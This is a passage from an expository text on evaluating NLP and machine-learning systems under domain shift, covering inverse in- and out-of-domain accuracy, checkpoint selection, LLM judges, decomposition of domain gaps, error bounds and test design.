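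Higher in-domain accuracy can also go with lower accuracy on new domains. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten networks for Camelyon17 that differed only in their random seeds. They retrained the last layer of each with ten new seeds and for one to ten passes over the data, which gave 1,000 models. For nearly all of the networks, the versions with higher in-domain accuracy tended to do worse at the new hospital. They then trained more versions with a method that pushes them to rely on different features, which produced a wider range of scores. Across these versions, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with in-domain accuracy, then fell as in-domain accuracy kept rising.

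Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. They took their 1,000 models, kept only those trained for ten passes over the data, and plotted all ten networks together. The falling pattern disappeared, leaving a vertical line of models with nearly equal in-domain scores and very different scores at the new hospital. A study that keeps only the version of each model with the best in-domain score has the same problem, because it discards the versions that would reveal a trade-off.

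Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) argued in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that a method for training on one domain and working in another is incomplete without a rule for choosing among trained versions. When they implemented ordinary training carefully, it matched or beat the specialised methods on seven datasets. But under the common rule of taking the version with the best in-domain score, a method that gives up some in-domain accuracy to do better elsewhere can never win.

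It is hard to say how much weight the inverse pattern deserves. The clearest plots come from simple classifiers on top of frozen networks, trained with a method few developers use, and the normally trained versions differed little in-domain. However, Teney and colleagues found the pattern to some extent in four of five other datasets, using standard training methods. They also cite another group's published results, in which three natural language inference benchmarks with severe changes of domain showed an inverse relation, while question-answering benchmarks with milder changes showed a positive one. Teney and colleagues suggest that the size of the change matters, because larger changes make more of the features that helped in training misleading. They describe this ordering as informal and say that nobody can yet estimate how often the inverse case occurs.

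Their explanation is the same as for the cue and the signal earlier. They prove that, for a linear model, adding a misleading feature can lower the error in-domain and raise it elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy training labels, together with many features irrelevant to the task, can also be enough to make the correlation negative.

On many datasets, systems with higher in-domain accuracy also have higher out-of-domain accuracy. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these datasets are poor tests for shortcuts. They work out the conditions under which a change of domain exposes a system's reliance on a shortcut, and under those conditions the two accuracies should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the popular benchmarks do show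 one. If they are right, the pattern is common partly because of the test sets researchers happened to build, and a developer can't assume it will hold for the next source. Shortcuts also cause problems for methods that estimate out-of-domain accuracy without labelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they failed on datasets with strong shortcuts between subgroups and recovered when the subgroups no longer came with a shortcut.

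Out-of-domain accuracy can rise with in-domain accuracy overall but fall with it on some groups of examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such groups within standard out-of-domain test sets. They found them in widely used benchmarks, and some made up more than half of the test set. MIT's own account of the study, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (MIT EECS), gives the example of chest X-rays. Models that improved diagnosis overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions or an enlarged central chest cavity, and the model with the best average could be the worst one for 6 to 75 percent of the new data.

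A search for examples that break a pattern will usually find some, even in noise, so these percentages don't measure how often a developer would choose badly. The better evidence that the effect is real is that the examples form recognisable medical groups. The effect would change which model to buy for a hospital that treats many patients with pleural conditions.

### Choosing a version by its English score

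Developers also use in-domain scores earlier, to choose among versions of a system saved during training. In zero-shot transfer from English, the standard practice was to keep the version that scored best on English development data.

*Don't Use English Dev* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared four published results for multilingual BERT on MLDoc, a set of news stories to sort by topic. English accuracy ranged only from 93.2 to 94.2 percent, while Japanese accuracy ranged from 56.5 to 73.2 percent, and no research group was consistently ahead across the languages.

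They then fine-tuned the model ten times with different random seeds, choosing a version by English score each time. The ten chosen versions scored within 0.9 points of each other in English, but their French scores varied by 15 points, from 63.4 to 78.4. On XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, the spread was smaller, at most 4.3 points. But on test sets of this size, a difference of 2.5 points is statistically significant by the usual test, so a group could still publish a new record that came from a lucky seed.

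Keung and colleagues tested whether English scores were any guide by drawing random pairs of saved versions and counting how often the English and target-language scores moved in the same direction. Chance would give 50 percent. On MLDoc, the scores moved together 59 percent of the time for Spanish and 42 percent for Japanese, and on XNLI they did so 35 percent of the time for Turkish. A development set in the target language gave the right direction at least 90 percent of the time on MLDoc.

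The Turkish figure is the most telling because the XNLI test sentences are translations of the English ones, so a difference in subject matter can't explain it. Keung and colleagues think that as fine-tuning on English alone continues, the model gets better at English but loses some of what it learned in pretraining about how languages correspond. The shift here is mainly in language rather than domain, but the developer makes the same selection error as at the new hospital, continuing to train because the only score they see is still rising.

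They propose publishing an "oracle" score next to the usual one. The developer still fine-tunes on English but uses a development set in the target language to pick the version. An oracle score is an upper bound, and it requires labelled data that a developer working zero-shot may not have, but it prevents an unlucky choice of version from being mistaken for a weakness of the method.

### Judge models: the larger model got worse

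Developers now often use language models to grade the output of other language models. Such a judge reads an instruction, an answer and a set of scoring criteria, and gives a score from 1 to 5. In *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri (2026) fine-tuned judges from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Latxa, a model adapted to Basque. They trained the judges on English, Spanish and Basque versions of a large collection of graded answers.

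The in-domain test, RECON, was built with the same kind of procedure as the training data. A GPT model (GPT-4o for RECON) wrote the scoring criteria and then wrote answers meant to deserve each score. People scored the answers in the out-of-domain test, FLASK. The table gives the English results. Correlation measures how closely a judge's scores rise and fall with the reference scores. Error is the mean squared difference between them, so lower is better.

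| Judge | RECON correlation | RECON error | FLASK correlation | FLASK error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, not fine-tuned | 0.526 | 1.978 | 0.301 | 3.161 |
| 8B, fine-tuned | 0.841 | 0.716 | 0.393 | 3.840 |
| 70B, not fine-tuned | 0.803 | 0.871 | 0.594 | 1.476 |
| 70B, fine-tuned | 0.900 | 0.470 | 0.440 | 3.016 |

A developer who tested only on RECON would choose the fine-tuned 70B model, which is best there on both measures. On FLASK, its correlation is 0.15 lower than that of the same model without fine-tuning, and its typical error is about 1.7 points on a five-point scale, compared with 1.2. The loss is larger if the choice is only between the fine-tuned 8B model and the 70B model without fine-tuning. The 8B model does slightly better on RECON, but on FLASK the 70B model's correlation is 0.20 higher and its squared error is less than half as large.

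In English, Spanish and Basque, fine-tuning raised the 8B model's correlation on both tests, and it raised the 70B model's on RECON but lowered it on FLASK. The errors were less consistent across languages. The 8B model's FLASK error got worse in English and Spanish even though its correlation improved, which can happen when a judge orders answers slightly better but gives scores that are further off. In Basque, fine-tuning lowered both models' FLASK error, so a developer who cared only about squared error would have been right to pick the fine-tuned 70B model.

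Zubiaga and colleagues suggest that the small model initially lacked grading ability, so any extra examples helped, while the large model could already grade fairly well and became biased during training. With each pass over the training data, the large model gave the top score of 5 more often. Its agreement with people improved slightly on conciseness and readability but declined on logical correctness and factuality.

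Part of the drop on FLASK probably occurs because people set the reference scores, and a judge that learned what counts as a 4 from GPT-generated data will disagree with people who have a different idea of it. The scoring standard has changed, as it does between datasets that define hate speech differently. This doesn't make the in-domain ranking reliable, because developers usually want a judge that agrees with people.

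### Whether one out-of-domain test predicts another

A developer who doesn't trust the in-domain score may add one test set from another source and choose a system by its score there. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one such test predicts success on others. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models on at most 128 examples of natural language inference and tested them on eight datasets for that task. The table shows the accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI. Guessing scores 50 percent on every test.

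| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-domain) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI | 53.0 | 65.4 |
| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

After training on SNLI, the in-domain score picked the better system reasonably well, since OLMo2 led on SNLI and also had the higher average on the other seven datasets, 70 against 64. A single extra test could give a very different picture. OPT appeared to have learned the task when tested on MNLI, but it did no better than guessing on PAWS. It scored 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail and 22 points lower on WNLI. After training on MNLI instead, OPT led in-domain by 1.6 points, while OLMo2's average elsewhere was 3.6 points higher. OPT's lead meant little, because in-domain scores varied by much more than 1.6 points between the three training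 runs.

Strong models tend to do better on everything, which would make any two tests look related. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues tested each model at many points during fine-tuning and fitted a curve predicting its score on each outside test from its in-domain score at the same point. They then subtracted the predicted scores from the actual ones and correlated the remainders for every pair of tests. The remainders for the same two tests could be positively correlated for some models and negatively correlated for others, with no pattern by model size or training set.

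The in-domain score could still be useful on average, because the method subtracts its contribution before looking for other factors. The results do show that what remains is not a single quality called robustness that one extra test could measure. The study covers one task and small training sets, and Boglioni and colleagues could not determine whether the models had seen some of the tests in pretraining.

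Comparisons of ready-made models show similar disagreements between domains. *CoEval* (2026) ranked the same six models on clinical, coding, legal and mathematical tasks, using a panel of other models as judges. Agreement between domains averaged 0.19 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Two domains therefore put a given pair of models in the same order only about 60 percent of the time. The model with the best pooled score came first in just one domain, but it never came lower than third. With only six models, a few close results can also change tau a great deal, so trusting the pooled ranking may have done little harm.

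Changing the language of a test can also change how systems rank. *SEATauBench* (2026) adapts a test of customer-service agents to Southeast Asian languages. The model Kimi-K2.5 solved the most tasks on average both in English and after full adaptation, but it fell slightly behind GPT-5-mini on the adapted retail tasks, 48 percent to 51. Retail was Qwen3-235B's best domain in English, with 59 percent of tasks solved, but its worst after adaptation, with 25 percent.

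An overall ranking can be most misleading for a specialized model. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) compared search models, which find the documents that answer a query, across many collections. The model in 28th place overall, ruri-v3-310m, ranked first on the Japanese benchmark.

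## How to measure and report the loss outside the training domain

A developer who has chosen a system still needs to know how much accuracy it will lose on new text and whether better training data would recover it. The raw domain gap is a poor guide to either, because part of the gap may come from the new text being harder, as it probably did with the Yoruba film dialogue.

### Difficulty and domain change

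Write A(S→T) for the accuracy of a system trained on domain S and tested on domain T. The domain gap is then A(S→S) − A(S→T). Subtracting and adding A(T→T), the accuracy of a system trained and tested on the new domain, gives

A(S→S) − A(S→T) = [A(S→S) − A(T→T)] + [A(T→T) − A(S→T)].

The difference A(S→S) − A(T→T) measures how much harder T is than S when each has a system trained for it. The difference A(T→T) − A(S→T) measures the accuracy lost on T by training on S instead of T.

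Suppose a tagger trained on news scores 90 percent on news and 70 percent on speech, and a tagger trained on speech scores 78 percent on speech. Of the 20 points lost, 12 come from speech being harder to tag and 8 come from the change of domain. A developer who collects speech data for training can expect to recover about 8 points.

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, showed that even the sign of a raw gap can mislead. In their example, a model trained on domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on both B and C. A model trained on B scores 80 on B, so the A-trained model is 5 points behind there. A model trained on C scores only 70 on C, 5 points below the A-trained model, so none of the A-trained model's 15-point drop from A to C is a loss from changing domain. The C-trained model scores 85 on A, which appears to be a 15-point gain,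 but it is still 5 points behind the A-trained model.

They also built datasets for seven language tasks, with five or six domains per task and equal amounts of training data in each domain. The average loss depended heavily on the task. With the model RoBERTa-large, F1 fell from 73.3 to 49.4 in aspect-based sentiment analysis, which finds what a reviewer likes or dislikes about a product, but only from 82.0 to 81.7 in question answering. The question-answering domains were all topics within Wikipedia, so this result is weak evidence that the loss would be small on other kinds of text.

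In these averages, researchers use each domain equally often for training and testing, so differences in difficulty cancel and the mean raw gap equals the mean loss from domain change. The differences do not cancel when researchers test on a single outside dataset, especially one built to be hard. In natural language inference, the standard deviation across pairs of domains was 3.1 points for the raw gap but only 1.3 for the loss from domain change, so most of the variation in the raw gaps came from how hard the domains were.

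### Conditions for a fair split

The two systems need training sets of equal size. In the Yoruba study, the news model had over 30 times as many training sentences as a model trained on any one of the new domains. Falola and colleagues report that the model trained on 200 sentences from blogs had an F1 of 5.7 on blogs, while the news-trained model reached 59.1. With these figures, the equation splits the 29-point gap into 82 points from difficulty and minus 53 points from training on the wrong domain. The second figure is negative because 200 sentences were far too few, not because training on the wrong domain helps. Cutting the larger training set to the size of the smaller one would fix the comparison, though the result would then hold only for small training sets.

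The annotators of both domains also need to follow the same rules. Otherwise a system trained on T learns T's conventions and a system trained on S cannot, so the measured loss from changing domain includes the disagreement between annotators. Falola and colleagues avoided much of this problem by training their annotators on the news dataset's guidelines.

Where the labelling rules differ, relabelling a sample of the new data under the old rules shows how much of the loss comes from that difference. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the general formula, which splits a change in error into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a changed relation between inputs and labels. For example, a hate-speech detector might be wrong on 10 percent of posts from its training platform. On a new platform, it might be wrong on 18 percent of posts under the original definition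 of hate and 30 percent under the new platform's definition. The new posts would then account for 8 points of the extra error and the new definition for 12.

A(T→T) is an in-domain score, so overlap or shortcuts can inflate it even when sizes and rules are equal. An inflated A(T→T) makes the new domain look easier than it is and overstates the loss from changing domains.

### When the loss runs in one direction only

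*From N-grams to Pre-trained Multilingual Models For Language Identification* reports that F1 on South African languages fell by roughly 4 to 5 points when Vuk-trained models were tested on NCHLT, but scores rose in the reverse test. The table gives F1 for three of the models, with the training collection named first.

| Model | Vuk→Vuk | Vuk→NCHLT | NCHLT→NCHLT | NCHLT→Vuk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
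| XLM-R base | 97.1 | 91.4 | 93.2 | 95.6 |
| Afro-XLMR base | 97.7 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 96.3 |
| Serengeti | 98.3 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 97.7 |

The paper does not state which collection the scores in the Vuk→Vuk column come from, but the reported drop of 4 to 5 points implies that it is Vuk. If so, the Vuk-trained Serengeti lost 3.4 points on NCHLT but did as well there as the Serengeti trained on NCHLT, so the whole loss came from NCHLT being harder. The NCHLT-trained Serengeti gained 2.9 points on Vuk, because Vuk is easier.

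NCHLT and Vuk probably contributed equal numbers of training sentences, although the researchers suggest that NCHLT offered more examples and a larger vocabulary. They used the same number of training sentences for every language, and their combined training set is exactly twice the size of the Vuk one. If NCHLT had been the better training material, the model trained on it would have scored best on Vuk, but it came 0.6 points behind.

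Averaging the raw gaps in both directions cancels the difference in difficulty between the test sets and leaves the average loss from the domain change. For these three models, that loss is between 0.3 and 1.7 points, well below the reported 4 to 5. If a system loses about as much in one direction as it gains in the other, one test set is probably harder, whereas losses in both directions suggest a real mismatch between the domains. The English discourse parsers were an intermediate case, since 6.6 points of the newspaper parser's 11.2-point loss on span came from the difficulty of the test set and 4.6 from the domain change.

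### A theoretical bound and why it seldom helps

Often nobody has training data for the new domain, so A(T→T) is unknown. Theorists have asked how much a developer can infer from labelled data in S and unlabelled data in T. The classic answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For a task with two classes and any classifier h from a family H, they prove that, with high probability,

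error of h on T ≤ error of h on S + ½ d(S, T) + λ + sampling term.

The error of h on S is the ordinary in-domain error. Two classifiers from the family may disagree on a different share of inputs from S than from T, and half the distance d(S, T) is the largest such difference over all pairs. Estimating the distance requires only unlabelled data. The term λ, the best joint error, is the lowest total error on S and T that any single classifier in the family achieves. It is large when the labelling rule changes, for example if "it doesn't run" is a complaint in software reviews but praise in mascara reviews.

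The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. On T, the error of h is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree. That rate is higher on T than on S by at most half the distance, and on S they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. The error of h on T is therefore at most its error on S, plus half the distance, plus λ, the sum of the errors of h* on S and T. With an in-domain error of 10 percent, a half-distance of 25 points and a λ of 6 points, the error on T is at most 41 percent, before allowing for sampling. So a system with 90 percent accuracy in-domain is guaranteed only 59 percent on T, where guessing gives 50.

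Real data usually give a worse bound. Estimating λ requires labels from T, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that with enough of those labels, there would be no need to adapt a classifier from S. Computing the distance exactly is intractable, so they approximated it by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If that classifier is right 90 percent of the time, the estimated distance is 2 × (1 − 2 × 0.1) = 1.6, and half of it is 0.8, already far above the error rate of guessing. But book reviews are easy to tell from clothing reviews even if "excellent" is praise in both. In their test on product reviews, the estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was well above ½.

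They left out the sampling term on the grounds that their unlabelled samples were large. But with their classifier's 1,600 word features and 5,000 unlabelled reviews from each domain, the formula gives a term of about 9.7 at 95 percent confidence, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would take nearly 100 million reviews from each domain. Still, their approximate bound matched the shape of the real error curves well enough to help choose how much weight to give a small labelled sample from T in training.

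Later bounds have similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, reviewed 25 of them and found that none of the original papers had computed the whole bound. They tested four on images of digits and on chest X-rays, and all four allowed an error rate above 100 percent. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to set the starting point of the analysis. But they had designed the experiments to be favourable, so the labelling rule was the same in S and T, and every kind of input in T also appeared in S. Unlabelled data are not enough to confirm the first condition.

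Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) give a more usable method in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the system on S and disagree with it as much as possible on T. If the critic rarely disagrees with the system on T even after this training, the system is probably accurate there. Suppose the system's error on S is 8 percent, and the critic disagrees with it on 3 percent of S and 25 percent of T. With 5,000 items from each domain, the error on T is at most 8 + (25 − 3) + 3.9, or about 34 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

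This bound assumes that, from S to T, the system's disagreement with the true labels rises no more than its disagreement with the critic. In experiments on image datasets the bound almost always held, while earlier methods for estimating accuracy without labels tended to overestimate it, especially where it was lowest. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that the result depends on how well training finds the critic. *ODD* (2025), a refinement of the bound, exceeded its permitted failure rate at a few confidence levels. Rosenfeld and Garg say that no one can bound the error on a new domain without assumptions. If a developer can get a few hundred labelled items from T, they are better evidence than any of these bounds.

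### Paired baselines in WILDS

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) built the *WILDS* benchmark, an early large attempt to pair each out-of-domain score with a suitable in-domain one. It contains ten datasets with realistic changes of domain, including the Camelyon17 tissue images from the ranking studies. They argued that the in-domain baseline should use the test domain, not the training domain, because the test domain may be harder in itself. For example, a program that counts wheat heads in photographs may do worse in North America than in Europe simply because wheat grows more densely in some regions, and training it on North American fields would not remove that difficulty.

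The cleanest baseline comes from training and testing on T, but this needs as much labelled data from T as from S, which none of the ten datasets had. Where possible, Koh and colleagues replaced part of the S training data with data from T and tested on T. This needs less labelled data from T, but the model has to fit both domains, so the baseline may be slightly low. It also leaves less T data for testing. Where many similar sources, such as camera sites, had been randomly assigned to S or T, they kept the ordinary in-domain score, since neither domain should be harder. The table shows five of the ten datasets. The measures differ from row to row, so scores are comparable only within a row.

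| Task and outside test | In-domain baseline | In-domain | Outside | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat heads, new regions | Mixed training data | 63.3 | 49.6 | 13.7 |
| Land use from satellites, later years, worst region | Mixed training data | 48.6 | 32.3 | 16.3 |
| Animal species, new cameras | Training cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 |
| Code completion, new projects | Training projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |
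| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | Average over all comments | 92.2 | 56.0 | 36.2 |

These gaps are not an estimate of the typical loss, because Koh and colleagues picked datasets that showed large drops. They left out datasets where a real change of source caused little or no loss, such as sentiment classification of Amazon reviews across product categories and years.

### Test designs and their costs

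A train-by-test matrix trains one system on each domain and tests every system on all of them, as in the hate speech study with 14 languages. It is the only design that allows the full split for every pair of domains. It also takes the most work, since every domain needs its own training data and the number of scores grows with the square of the number of domains. For this reason, Calderon and colleagues cut their experiments with prompted language models to three domains per task.

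Leaving one dataset out requires fewer tests. The developer trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The result estimates how well a system trained on all the available data would do on a new source. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) uses this method on five collections of facial-expression data and shows why base rates should be reported with the scores. A raised upper lip occurs in 65 percent of one collection and 1 percent of another. A program that reported a raised lip every time would have an F1 of 79 on the first and 2 on the second, with no difference in skill.

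A result on a held-out dataset also needs a baseline. *REVELIO* (2025), a study of programs that estimate people's mental workload, held out a memory test, a driving application and two video games in turn. It compared each result with that of a model trained on the held-out domain itself, and cut the mixed training sets to the size of the single-domain ones so that extra data could not explain any gain from variety. The size-matched mixture was significantly better than a single training domain in only one of eight comparisons, and significantly worse on driving.

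Test-only datasets cost the least to build, but they give only A(S→T), not A(T→T). With the six discourse datasets, this made it impossible to tell how much of the 8- to 10-point loss came from harder test data. Setting aside part of such a dataset for further training gives at least a rough reference for A(T→T), as it did for the fine-tuned detector of machine-written academic text.

For a system that will keep processing data from the same source, the natural test outside the training domain uses data from a later period. The developer trains on data up to a cut-off date and tests on data after it, as WILDS does with satellite images. This needs no new annotation rules, but it keeps the newest data out of training, and a single cut-off date captures only one change over time. A newspaper test set that starts just before an election may be quite unlike articles from the year after. Repeating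 the test with several cut-off dates would show how much the result depends on the date chosen.

A worst-domain score can show that a system works poorly for some users when an average would hide it, but noise tends to make that score too low. Suppose a system is truly 80 percent accurate on each of ten domains and each test set has 100 items. The standard error of each score is 4 points, and the lowest of the ten scores will be about 74 on average. Reports should therefore give the test set size with the worst-domain score and, ideally, results on a second sample from the same domain.

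The choice of domains usually adds much more uncertainty to a score than the choice of test items. *From tests to effect sizes* (Sälevä, Ataman and Lignos, 2025) made the same comparison for languages, using four language models on a multilingual question-answering test. Drawing a new sample of questions and answers within one language moved a score by about 1 point, while the standard deviation between languages was 5 to 12 points. The same reasoning applies to domains. The news-trained Yoruba model averaged 67.1 on five new domains, with a standard deviation of 11.9 between them. If those five were a random sample of Yoruba text domains, the 95 percent interval for the average over all such domains would run from about 52 to 82.

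Averages over held-out domains often come with an error bar that covers only the variation between repeated training runs, and that bar can be narrow even when results differ greatly between domains. *DGSAM* (2025), a study of training methods for image classifiers, reports the standard deviations across runs and across domains separately, and other work could easily do the same.

### Objections to testing outside the domain

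The choice of an outside domain is partly arbitrary. A developer who wants to report a small loss can test on a second newspaper, and a critic who wants a large one can test on poetry. Adjusting for the difficulty of each domain limits this freedom but does not remove it, because poetry may also be further from the training data. The better protection is to name the test domains before scoring anything, choose them from the system's likely uses, and publish every result. The in-domain test is no less arbitrary, because it usually comes from the one newspaper or website that had labeled text.

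When different annotators labeled the outside test set, the score does not isolate the effect of new text. But a hospital or publisher that buys a system will judge it by its own standards, so the loss is real for that user. A report should include the full loss and state that the annotation guidelines differed.

Outside test sets are often small, so they can establish large differences in accuracy but not small ones. With 500 items at 70 percent accuracy, the 95 percent interval is about 4 points either way, which is narrow enough to establish a 20-point loss if the items are independent. The loss due to domain change, A(T→T) − A(S→T), is easier to measure than the raw gap because both scores come from the same test items. If the scores are 78 and 70 percent and exactly one of the two systems is right on 20 percent of the items, the standard error of the 8-point difference is 2.0 points,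 compared with 2.8 for two separate sets of 500.

A broad test may be pointless for a product with a narrow use. In aspect-based sentiment analysis, Calderon and colleagues' best fine-tuned model scored 74.4 in-domain, and GPT-4 with four examples in its prompt scored 51.0. Outside the domain they scored about the same, 47.2 and 47.9. The in-domain scores matter more to a company that only reads laptop reviews and has laptop reviews to train on. But even a wildlife project that always photographs the same species may cover more than one domain. In WILDS, macro-averaged F1 fell from 47 to 31 when the photographs came from new cameras. A test on next month's data, or on the next site, would suit a narrow product better than a broad test.

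### A results table

The table below continues the tagger example with invented figures. The tagger was trained on 200,000 words published in one newspaper from 2015 to 2019. Each comparison tagger was trained on 200,000 words from the test source, and all the annotators followed the same guidelines. Each score is the mean of five training runs, and the ± figures are 95 percent intervals from resampling whole documents. If there were no training data for speech, the comparison cell would read "not available", to show that part of the 20-point gap may exist because speech is harder to tag.

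| Test source | Test documents | Trained on the newspaper | Trained on the test source | Raw gap | Cost of domain change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same newspaper, 2015–2019 (in-domain) | 200 | 90 ± 1 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Same newspaper, 2024 | 100 | 88 ± 1 | 89 | 2 | 1 |
| Wikipedia articles | 80 | 85 ± 2 | 88 | 5 | 3 |
| Product reviews | 150 | 81 ± 2 | 87 | 9 | 6 |
| Speech transcripts | 40 | 70 ± 4 | 78 | 20 | 8 |
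| Mean of the four outside sources | | 81.0 | 85.5 | 9.0 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation across the four | | 7.9 | 5.1 | 7.9 | 3.1 |
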